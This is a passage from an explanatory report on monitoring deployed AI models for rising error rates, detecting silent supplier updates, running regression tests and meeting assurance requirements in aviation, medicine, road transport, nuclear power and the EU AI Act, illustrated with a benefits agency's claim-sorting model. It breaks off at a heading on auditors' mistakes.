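Raising the review rate from 1% to 5% is clearly worthwhile. The agency gains little from going beyond 10%, because most of the remaining delay is the wait for answers, which Solozobov calls the blind period. If the agency kept review at 10% and cut this wait to five days, the alarm would come after 13 days and about 99 wrong decisions. The blind period lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine.

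Smaller rises take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 2.28% to 4% requires checking about 570 claims. If 1% of claims are reviewed, that takes 600 days, during which there would be 2,400 wrong decisions. The smaller rise would therefore do more total harm before anyone noticed it.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, points out that overall figures can also hide failures in small groups. When delivery-app workers file 1% of claims, an office that checks one random claim a day will see one of theirs about every 100 days. The office should check more of their claims, then weight the results to get the overall rate.

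### False alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies each time the agency runs the test. An office that checked a fresh batch of claims every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even with a stable model. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that a fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator keeps repeating it.

"Anytime-valid" tests limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes the idea as gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and makes bets that are fair if nothing has changed. To look for a rise from 2.28% to 7.6%, the gambler's money changes after each checked claim as follows:

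- after a wrong decision, it grows by a factor of 7.6/2.28 = 3.33
- after a right decision, it shrinks by a factor of 92.4/97.72 = 0.946

If the error rate is still 2.28%, these factors average exactly 1, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The agency therefore raises the alarm at $20. If the rate is 7.6% from the start, the alarm comes after about 90 checked claims on average, not many more than the fixed test requires.

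However, the gambler usually loses money while nothing is wrong. After a year with one checked claim a day, the $1 would typically have shrunk to about $0.00005, and a later rise would take roughly 250 extra claims to detect. The gambler would do best to bet nothing until a shift happens, but nobody knows when that will be. Restarting with $1 every few months avoids most of the loss, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

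The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) gives the examples of stopping a production line and denying loans by default. Solozobov adds that false alarms reduce operators' trust. The agency could limit the harm by using the input test only to trigger more checking. If the PSI passed 0.2, the agency could review 10% of claims instead of 1%, and stop payments only if the labelled audit confirmed a problem.

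### What to do after an alarm

Some participants in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan should be once a monitor had found an anomaly. Hodge and colleagues treat this plan as part of deployment and call it an update strategy. It sets out the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact and how to fix the cause. The agency has five main options for the immediate action.

| Response | At the benefits agency | Main drawback |
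|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The model answers only when its confidence passes a higher threshold | Confident errors still get through |
| Hand over to a person | Caseworkers decide the affected claims | There may be too few caseworkers |
| Fall back to a simpler system | Hand-written rules pay only the plainest claims | More valid claims have to wait |
| Narrow the operating domain | The model stops handling delivery-app claims | The agency has to know which claims are affected |
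| Withdraw | The agency turns the model off | Every claimant may face delays |

For vehicles and drones, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar fallback, in which a monitor switches control from the learned component to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour. The paper also recommends that components report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat unreliable output as fact.

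In the delivery-app example, narrowing the domain is probably the best choice. Caseworkers would handle 20 claims a day, and the model's error rate on the rest would return to 2%. If the agency couldn't tell which claims were affected, it would have to choose a broader response. It should first rule out a simple fault, such as a form that has stopped recording income.

The agency also has to deal with the decisions it has already made. About 660 of the 836 wrong ones would be among the 2,200 delivery-app claims. Rechecking those claims would find most of the mistakes, but the agency can do this only if it can identify them from its logs.

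Rao and colleagues report a concern that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. If a caseworker spends ten minutes on each claim, an agency with 10,000 claims a month would need about 11 full-time caseworkers to review them all. An agency that has moved its caseworkers to other work can't realistically do this.

Reviewers' mistakes also delay an alarm. If they notice only 80% of the model's errors, a rise in the error rate from 2.28% to 7.6% appears as a rise from 1.8% to 6.1%, and detecting it takes about 98 checked claims instead of 78. A caseworker who sees the model's answer first may tend to agree with it, so an audit should hide that answer. The agency can test its reviewers by adding claims whose right answers it already knows.

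### Changes made by the supplier

A supplier can change a model without changing the name customers use for it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour without matching public disclosure. The supplier may have retrained the model, edited its standing instructions, adjusted a safety filter or sent some requests to a different model.

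Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, and five documented how to request a fixed snapshot. Only two published a list showing which snapshot each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one tested in the company's published safety evaluations. One person scored the companies, mostly from public documents, so the results reflect what companies disclose, not how carefully they manage changes internally.

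The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced these in its release notes, so customers who read them would have known. Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, and an old code still identifies exactly the same version.

Outsiders can detect some changes to a model cheaply. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible first tokens (words or parts of words) and looked for lasting changes. They found 37 suspected changes across seven of ten providers, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. The method would cost about 14 cents a year per service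 at GPT-4.1's prices. However, it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and it can't identify what changed or whether the change matters.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need probabilities. The method involves finding prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, since even a tiny change in the model can alter which token is more likely.

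Suppliers can miss faults in their own services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025, and that the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At the peak, 16% of requests to one model were affected. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". The company also said that its privacy controls had slowed the investigation.

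In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes, each of which affected different users at different times. The model's parameters hadn't changed, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that direct access to the model was unaffected. A customer who had recorded only the model's version would have seen no change in that record.

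### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. The agency could set up a fixed suite as follows:

1. It collects claims with known right answers, including every important group, past failures and the most serious possible errors.
2. It runs them through the approved system and stores each answer with the date and version.
3. It reruns them every night, and before it adopts any announced change.
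4. It compares the answers one by one and blocks or reverses the change if any group falls below its limit.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the test suite whenever the supplier, model version, prompts or retrieval method changes, or after a major update to the document collection. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that customers should use a fixed model version where they can, so that they control when it changes.

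The claims-sorting model always gives the same answer to the same claim, so a single different answer means something has changed. If an update alters 1% of answers, a suite of 299 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. The agency learns of the change the same night because it already knows the right answers. Under FedRAMP's 10-business-day notice rule, an office that makes 100 decisions a day could make about 1,400 decisions before it heard that a model had been added.

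*RADE* (2026) measures the change between versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

*D* = the probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. Suppose a new version changes 40 answers in a suite of 1,000, correcting 25 old mistakes and making 15 new ones. *D* is 4% and overall accuracy has risen by one percentage point. The agency should still look at the 15, because they might all be delivery-app workers. For a system that writes letters, *D* can be zero even if the letters now contain false statements, since the outcome is still "answer". The agency would need to score the content separately.

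Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but tasks with a strict output format often broke, which an overall score could have hidden. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced update, but with so few runs, ordinary randomness could also explain the failure.

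A regression suite can't replace the labelled audit. The claims in it stay the same even when the real applicants change, and its stored answers become wrong when the law changes. An agency that relies on a supplier's model needs both, and should make sure that its contract allows the tests. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, some of them broad enough to discourage a cautious customer from testing.

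## What aviation, medicine, transport, nuclear and EU rules require

A US security authorisation does not require the benefits agency to run regression tests, audit a sample of decisions or set an error limit. By contrast, aviation and medical device regulators require evidence that a product works. They did so long before products contained AI, and they treat security as a separate question. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

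| Field | What the applicant submits | Who judges it | When the model changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Operating domain, evidence about data and learning, safety and security assessments | The EU's aviation regulator | Approval covers a frozen model | Aircraft rules bind; the AI material is guidance or draft |
| Aviation, US | Evidence that the system does its job and that its failures are tolerable | The US aviation regulator | Each new version goes through assurance | Aircraft rules bind; the regulator settles AI methods project by project |
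| Medicine, US | Performance evidence, cybersecurity evidence and, optionally, a plan for changes | The US medical device regulator | Significant changes need a new submission unless the plan covers them | The statute binds; AI guidance doesn't, and some is still in draft |
| Driverless cars, California | A permit application that names the operating domain | State regulators | The state can restrict the domain | Permit rules bind; the ISO standards are voluntary |
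| Nuclear, UK | A safety case | The nuclear regulator | The site operator has to control modifications | Licence conditions bind; advice on AI doesn't |
| High-risk AI, EU | Technical documents on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Often the provider itself | Substantial changes need a new assessment unless planned in advance | Binding, with duties that start in stages |

### Aviation

Aviation engineers normally break down a requirement for the whole aircraft into requirements for each system and each piece of software, then check that every part of the code traces back to one of them. This doesn't work for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a given parameter serves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says of learned models, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, that "those links are broken".

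The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" to fill the gap. In its Concept Paper of March 2024, EASA defines this as the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements and cope with data it hasn't seen. An applicant would do roughly the following:

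1. Identify the users, their tasks, and how the work is divided between them and the system.
2. Define the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and describe what happens when it isn't performing as expected.
3. Turn those conditions into more detailed limits for the learned component's inputs.
4. Use the limits to choose training and test data, and later to monitor the data in service.
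5. Show that the model performs well enough on unseen data and in all foreseeable conditions.
6. Assess safety, security and ethics, each separately.

EASA calls the system's operating conditions the operational domain and the learned component's limits the operational design domain. This can cause confusion because carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle's operating conditions. At the benefits agency, the system's conditions might be "new claims on the online form". The model's limits might be a declared monthly income of $0 to $6,000, with delivery-app workers making up 1% to 11% of claims. Anyone who compared the old files with those limits would see immediately if the files contained no incomes above $4,000.

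EASA also wants applicants to record where one range depends on another. For example, an air temperature of −50°C is normal at cruising altitude but not on a runway in Spain. A test set that treated temperature and altitude as unrelated would include many impossible combinations and perhaps too few real ones.

EASA doesn't specify tools or methods for any of this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for defining both domains and tries it on a collision avoidance system. The procedure gave more detailed limits than earlier attempts but covers only some of EASA's objectives.

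Collision avoidance is a popular test case partly because ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, relies on a large body of precalculated data that is hard to fit on certified hardware. A neural network can replace the data in much less memory but doesn't reproduce it perfectly. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the answers correct. Engineers can attempt this because they can check each of the network's answers against the original data. The benefits agency and developers of general-purpose chatbots have no equivalent set of right answers.

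EASA restricts what a learned component may do while assurance methods are immature. Aviation uses assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially limit models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models trained without labels to level D. It does not yet have an accepted way to show that a model meets some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. The guidance also covers only models that stay frozen after approval.

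The evidence needed also depends on how far people rely on the output. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need to be qualified if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By this reasoning, the claims-sorting model would need little evidence if caseworkers decided every claim without seeing its answer, but then the agency would have no reason to use the model.

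Binding US aircraft regulations already require a system to perform its intended function and its designer to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The FAA uses the term "learned AI" for a model that doesn't change in service. It expects the regulations to be adequate for learned AI but considers the existing software guidance inadequate. A manufacturer can retrain a model on data from real flights, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. "Learning AI", which keeps changing in service, is still a research topic.

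The intended function has to work for everyone it is meant for. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than others. Its designer would have to show that it works across the whole community of pilots, not just on average.

The FAA doubts that one type of evidence would suit every AI application. It works out with companies what evidence each project needs, using papers written for that project, and wants to gain experience first on lower-risk aircraft such as small drones. This approach seems right for a new technology, although outsiders will find it harder to know what standard a product has met. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ended in 2024, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

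Europe has more text, but most of it is in draft:

- In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would carry them into the rules for particular areas of aviation.
- In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.
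- Two matching industry standards, ED-324 and ARP6983, were expected in 2026. In February, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

### Medicine

A company generally has to send evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device in the United States. For an AI device, this includes evidence of how well the model performs for its intended use. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, said algorithms must be trained on data that reflect the intended population and should be validated in that population. A developer who followed this advice would have a good chance of finding a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study, if the "intended population" included patients at the hospitals that would buy the device.

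Cybersecurity is separate from model behaviour, and good evidence on one doesn't make up for missing evidence on the other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA traditionally dealt with cybersecurity through its quality-management regulation and guidance. Since 2023, the law has also required makers of connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components.

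The FDA clears most AI devices for sale because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, so a mediocre early device can set a low standard for later ones.

The most useful idea for other fields is probably the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes changes to its model before making them, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The last column gives a hypothetical example for the claims-sorting model.

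| Part | What it contains | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain every quarter on newly decided claims, with the same form and the same two answers |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release the update | Test on fresh claims with checked answers, and release only if the model meets every limit, including the one for delivery-app workers |
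| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how to reduce the risks | Caseworkers' mistakes could enter the training data, so a second caseworker rechecks a sample |

The manufacturer doesn't have to make a new submission for each change the plan covers. The Congressional Research Service explains that a change to a device with premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, generally requires a supplement. A change that is consistent with the plan doesn't need one, as long as the device remains safe and effective. If the benefits agency wanted its model to handle a second benefit, the change would be outside the plan above and would need a new review.

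FedRAMP also lets a provider add a model without asking permission first, but its rule depends on where the data go. Under a change control plan, by contrast, the regulator sees the performance test and the pass mark before anyone trains the new version.

Repeated attempts could undermine such a plan. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. A manufacturer that tested four such versions in a year would have a 19% chance of getting at least one through. A good protocol would therefore limit the number of attempts or make later tests stricter.

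Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software guides a person holding an ultrasound probe towards a usable picture of the heart. One of the studies behind the decision tested the whole task with the kind of user the software was meant to help. Eight nurses who weren't ultrasound specialists took pictures with the software's help, and five cardiologists judged whether the pictures were good enough for diagnosis.

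Congress gave FDA explicit authority over change control plans at the end of 2022. FDA's guidance on what to put in a plan, last issued in August 2025, makes nonbinding recommendations. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025 and is on FDA's "B-list" of documents to finalise if resources permit.

### Road transport

The car industry's older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software crash. ISO 21448, on what the industry calls the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car may mistake a white lorry for bright sky even though its camera works and its software runs as designed. A wrong "pay" on an honest claim is the same kind of failure.

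ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests. This search never really ends, but they try to show that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this thinking to AI in vehicles, including the AI's data, training and monitoring. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. Neither document is binding unless a law or contract requires its use. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and states such as California decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads.

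An authority can narrow a system's operating domain, as California did on 11 November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week after the order, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

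The order is consistent with the 82% reduction in injury crashes described earlier, because the human benchmark behind that figure excludes freeways. Withdrawing the whole service would have removed cars that seem safer than the human drivers who would replace them.

Narrowing the domain works only if the weakness is confined to the part the authority removes. Cities have construction closures too. If the cars misread closures in general, the order usefully lowers the speed at which they do so but doesn't fix the fault. An authority in this position should ask for tests of the same situation in the remaining domain.

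### Nuclear

The operator of a UK nuclear site must produce a safety case, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses. ONR commissioned advice from the safety consultancy Adelard on how AI might fit into this process. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) considers testing alone very unlikely to give the confidence needed in the AI component itself.

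UK policy calls for two kinds of justification for a computer-based system, and both are weaker when the system uses a learned model. "Production excellence" means the developers followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system. "Independent confidence building" means separate assessors thoroughly examined the system's fitness for purpose.

Good practice for AI is hard to define because the methods vary and soon go out of date. Following it would also achieve less than in ordinary engineering, where each stage of development is a chance to find faults introduced in earlier stages. A reviewer can read a design document and notice a missing case, but can't read a set of trained parameters in the same way.

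Independent assessors have a similar difficulty because, while they can sometimes prove that the program running the model is free of certain errors, they often have only black-box tests for the model's answers. Adelard points out that a model's output may change sharply between similar inputs. If the model is right about monthly incomes of $1,500 and $1,600, an assessor can't safely assume that it is right about $1,550.

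Adelard's treatment of failure helps justify the statistical methods described earlier. A fixed model's failures are in principle systematic, like those of other software, but Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random because nobody can characterise the inputs that cause them. Engineers have long experience with random failures, such as worn-out valves, but many of their techniques trace a system's failure to a particular component, which nobody can yet do inside a large neural network.

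Adelard therefore recommends looking at the whole system before the model. If the operator can tolerate the model's failures, or other equipment can catch them, the model itself needs less assurance. Three of its suggestions would make sense outside nuclear power as well:

- **Use AI where people can check the result first.** Design and maintenance may be better places to start than live control of a plant.
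- **Prefer the safer mistake.** A face recognition system at a gate can lean towards refusing entry. The claims-sorting model can lean towards "review", although a claimant who can't pay the rent might not call that safe.
- **Check that supervision can work.** The driver who supervises an automated car has to notice the danger and still have time to stop. Adelard warns against using a person as a "liability sink", who takes responsibility for errors they may be unable to identify.

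EASA also says that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. Adelard and both aviation regulators are wary of models that keep learning in service. Adelard says that to assure such a model, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

Adelard thinks language models generally can't be prevented from producing plausible but wrong output, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct it. Adelard also expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. A plant operator could then depend on AI-written software without having decided to use AI.

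The report has no legal force, and it calls for research on questions as basic as what counts as an AI failure. The plant's licence is binding and requires the operator to control modifications to the plant, which would presumably include replacing a model that affected safety.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout their life. The three have different content:

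- **Accuracy.** The provider has to state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans can help with this.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The Act names poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

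The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, also distinguishes security from accuracy and robustness. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI product that meets that law's essential security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, if the provider's declaration demonstrates the required level of protection. Article 12 explicitly leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements in place, so the provider must still show separately that its model meets them. US security authorisation would benefit from a similar statement that it does not cover accuracy or robustness.

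Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. This makes it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the score, but providers still choose it themselves because the Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy.

A provider uses a conformity assessment to show that its system meets the Act. For AI in products such as medical devices, this assessment is part of the product's existing approval process, which often involves an independent body. For most other high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and keeps the documents for the authorities. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

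Under the Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. If the benefits agency were in the EU, its claims-sorting model would almost certainly count. The agency would then have binding duties on accuracy and robustness, which it doesn't have under an authority to operate. However, no independent assessor would have to look at the evidence before the model went live.

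The rules for changes are similar to those under FDA's plans. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its first assessment don't count as substantial.

Harmonised standards are meant to specify what "appropriate" means. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. European standards bodies missed the original 2025 deadline for these standards. Without them, providers have to interpret Article 15 largely for themselves.

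The delay has affected the timetable. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As adopted, it applied Article 15 to systems like the claims sorter from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to link these dates to the availability of standards, with final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers should check the Act as amended before relying on either set of dates.

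The EU must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's draft specifications therefore refer to Article 15, although the article doesn't apply directly to aircraft.

### What transfers to general-purpose models

In all these fields, the applicant first states what the system is for, and the evidence is judged against that purpose. A general-purpose language model can draft a letter, write code or assess a benefit claim, so its supplier can't produce evidence for every use. The approach can still work for a particular deployment, because the customer can state what the model will be used for.

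Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, mainly to document their models. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Meeting these duties doesn't show that a model can do a particular task, such as sorting benefit claims. If an organisation takes a general-purpose system that isn't classed as high-risk and puts it to a high-risk use, the organisation legally becomes the provider and must show that the system is accurate.

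Rules that limit the consequences of errors also transfer well. EASA does not accept learned components at the top two assurance levels, and this rule can be applied without understanding how a model works. Until it had better evidence, an agency could similarly let a language model draft decisions on small payments but not on evictions.

Operating domains are harder to transfer to chat assistants. A car can use a map to stay off freeways, but a chat assistant receives free text, and someone asking about a building permit may go on to ask about tax. Keeping the assistant within its domain would probably take a second model to filter the questions, and that model would need testing too. It is also impossible to list the ranges and frequencies of free text as EASA wants for a learned component's inputs.

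A medical device manufacturer plans, tests and releases its own changes, but with a general-purpose model, the knowledge needed for change control is split between supplier and customer. The supplier knows what will change, while the customer knows how it uses the model and which tests matter. A contract could address this, for example by requiring the supplier to keep the old version available until the customer has tested the new one. Without some such arrangement, a customer's change control plan for the supplier's model would be mostly guesswork.

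The regulators haven't settled these questions either. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's draft specifications cover models trained with or without labelled examples and leave generative AI for later. In September 2026, EASA was still listing large language models among the emerging technologies to discuss at a conference.

Whether an agency could meet such rules therefore depends largely on how narrow the model's job is. An agency that uses a language model only to copy the income figure from payslips into a form can define the inputs, check the answers and block everything else, so it could meet most of an aviation or medical regulator's demands. An agency that gives all its staff an open chat window could not, even with a much better model, because it has no list of tasks to test.

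## Evidence accreditation bodies could require

Even with a competent test report, shift report and monitoring plan, the official who authorises the claims-sorting system has to decide whether the three together justify using the model. None of these documents contains the reasoning for that decision. An assurance case puts the reasoning in writing so that other people can check it for weak steps.

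### A short assurance case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument that uses a body of evidence to demonstrate a claim about a system. Its assumptions are statements the argument relies on but doesn't prove. A good case also lists doubts, known as defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false or the argument might not hold. Most standards specify only the evidence, and the NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* identifies the explicit argument as the main novelty of assurance cases.

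A case for the claims-sorting model could fit on one page. (A real one would also cover the separate limits on wrong payments and needless reviews.)

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its operating domain, the model gets at most 5% of claims wrong |
| Evidence: test report | 46 errors on 2,000 randomly chosen claims, or 2.3%, with a 95% upper limit of 2.9% |
| Evidence: shift report | 150 errors on a separate sample of 500 delivery-app claims, or 30% |
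| Evidence: monitoring plan | The agency counts delivery-app claims weekly and audits 5% of all decisions. If delivery-app claims pass 7% of the total, caseworkers take them over |
| Argument | The error rate is well inside the limit. Only growth in delivery-app claims is likely to push it over, and the agency will act before that happens |
| Assumptions | Apart from the delivery-app share, claims in service resemble the test claims. The income rules stay the same. Delivery-app workers tick the right box. Caseworkers' answers are correct |
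| Doubts | All the test claims came from one month, so seasonal workers may be missing |

The 7% figure allows for uncertainty in the two measured error rates. At the measured rates, the total error wouldn't pass 5% until delivery-app claims reached about 11% of all claims. At the upper limits of those rates, about 34% for delivery-app claims and 2.6% for the rest, the total could pass 5% at a share of about 7.6%.

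Now suppose an app appears that lets people rent out their driveways, and some of those people claim the benefit. The form has no box for driveway income, so they tick "self-employed". The first assumption to fail is that claims in service resemble the test claims, and it fails as soon as one of these claims arrives. The other assumptions still hold, and the test report is still accurate, but only for the older kinds of claim.

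The agency's claim about the model may stay true for some time. If driveway claims grow to 5% of the total and the model gets 30% of them wrong, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2.3% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.7%, which is within the limit. But the evidence no longer supports the agency's claim, and the monitoring plan would be slow to reveal the problem. The weekly count covers the wrong group, and an office that audits five claims a day would need more than five months to audit the about 850 claims needed to detect this rise reliably.

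A reader of the written case could have found this weakness before the app existed by asking what would happen if a claimant with a new kind of income ticked an existing box. The remedy takes little work. Caseworkers report any source of income that was missing from the test claims. The agency then adds a box for it to the form and keeps those claims away from the model until the model has passed a test on them.

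### Four proposals compared

Several groups have proposed what evidence an organisation should have to provide about a model. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes a repeatable process developed at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Kapusta and colleagues, from the Defense Department, MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, adapted many of its ideas to defence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method developed at the University of York for systems such as driverless cars.

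The remaining proposal began as a criticism of the draft EU AI Act. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) objected in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the draft demanded extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA uses their approach in its audit catalogue, which Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*.

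| Proposal | Main product | Strongest on | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins and colleagues | An assurance plan with 13 components | Who does what throughout the system's life | Pass marks |
| Kapusta and colleagues | An accepted assurance case and a plan to maintain it | Combining security, safety, legal and performance evidence | Pass marks, methods and roles |
| Hawkins and colleagues | A safety case for the learned component | Tracing a danger in the world to a requirement on the model | Whether the system's own safety requirements are right |
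| Schweighofer and colleagues | An audit and a certificate | Statistical evidence of performance | Models without a specific intended use |

The York method starts from the harm a system could cause. For example, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away, and engineers have to turn this into requirements they can test on the model. One such requirement is that each box the model draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.

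The rest of the system can make up for some of the model's errors. In another example, the model is right on only 80% of camera frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Consecutive frames look similar, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the York method to an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. That amount is reasonable for a braking system but would be too much for most office software. The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, although *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

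Nessler and colleagues are stricter about test data than the others. They require three things:

1. a definition of the application domain that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it
2. minimum performance requirements that come from an analysis of the risks
3. a valid statistical test of those requirements on independently drawn cases.

A score can't be interpreted without the sampling recipe. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% are red. If the testers choose parts at random, a model could score 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If they test equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the model is right on at least 60% of the red parts.

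Nessler and colleagues also reject rules that would require "representative" training data. Some examples affect training more than others, so balanced data can still produce a biased model, and only tests on the finished model can reveal the bias. They are right that good training data can't replace a test, but an assessor who sees the data may notice a shortcut, such as the old form number, that no tester has thought to look for.

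Kapusta and colleagues address a different problem, which is that each office checks only its own part of a system. Penetration testers may look for familiar software weaknesses but never test the model with slightly altered images, while a safety board confirms only that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both may then approve the system without anyone checking whether an altered image could make the robot move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues propose a single case that reuses each office's evidence, but they acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

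This evidence does not replace security work. Schweighofer and colleagues expect AI systems with relevant risks to have a separate security certification, and *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), another assessment catalogue, excludes hardware security and code quality from its scope.

### Mistakes that auditors met

TÜV AUSTRIA presented its first catalogue in 2021, and Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) summarised it in a white paper, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. That catalogue covered only models trained on labelled examples, in uses where errors matter little. The company has since audited several AI systems in production. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from those audits, including these:

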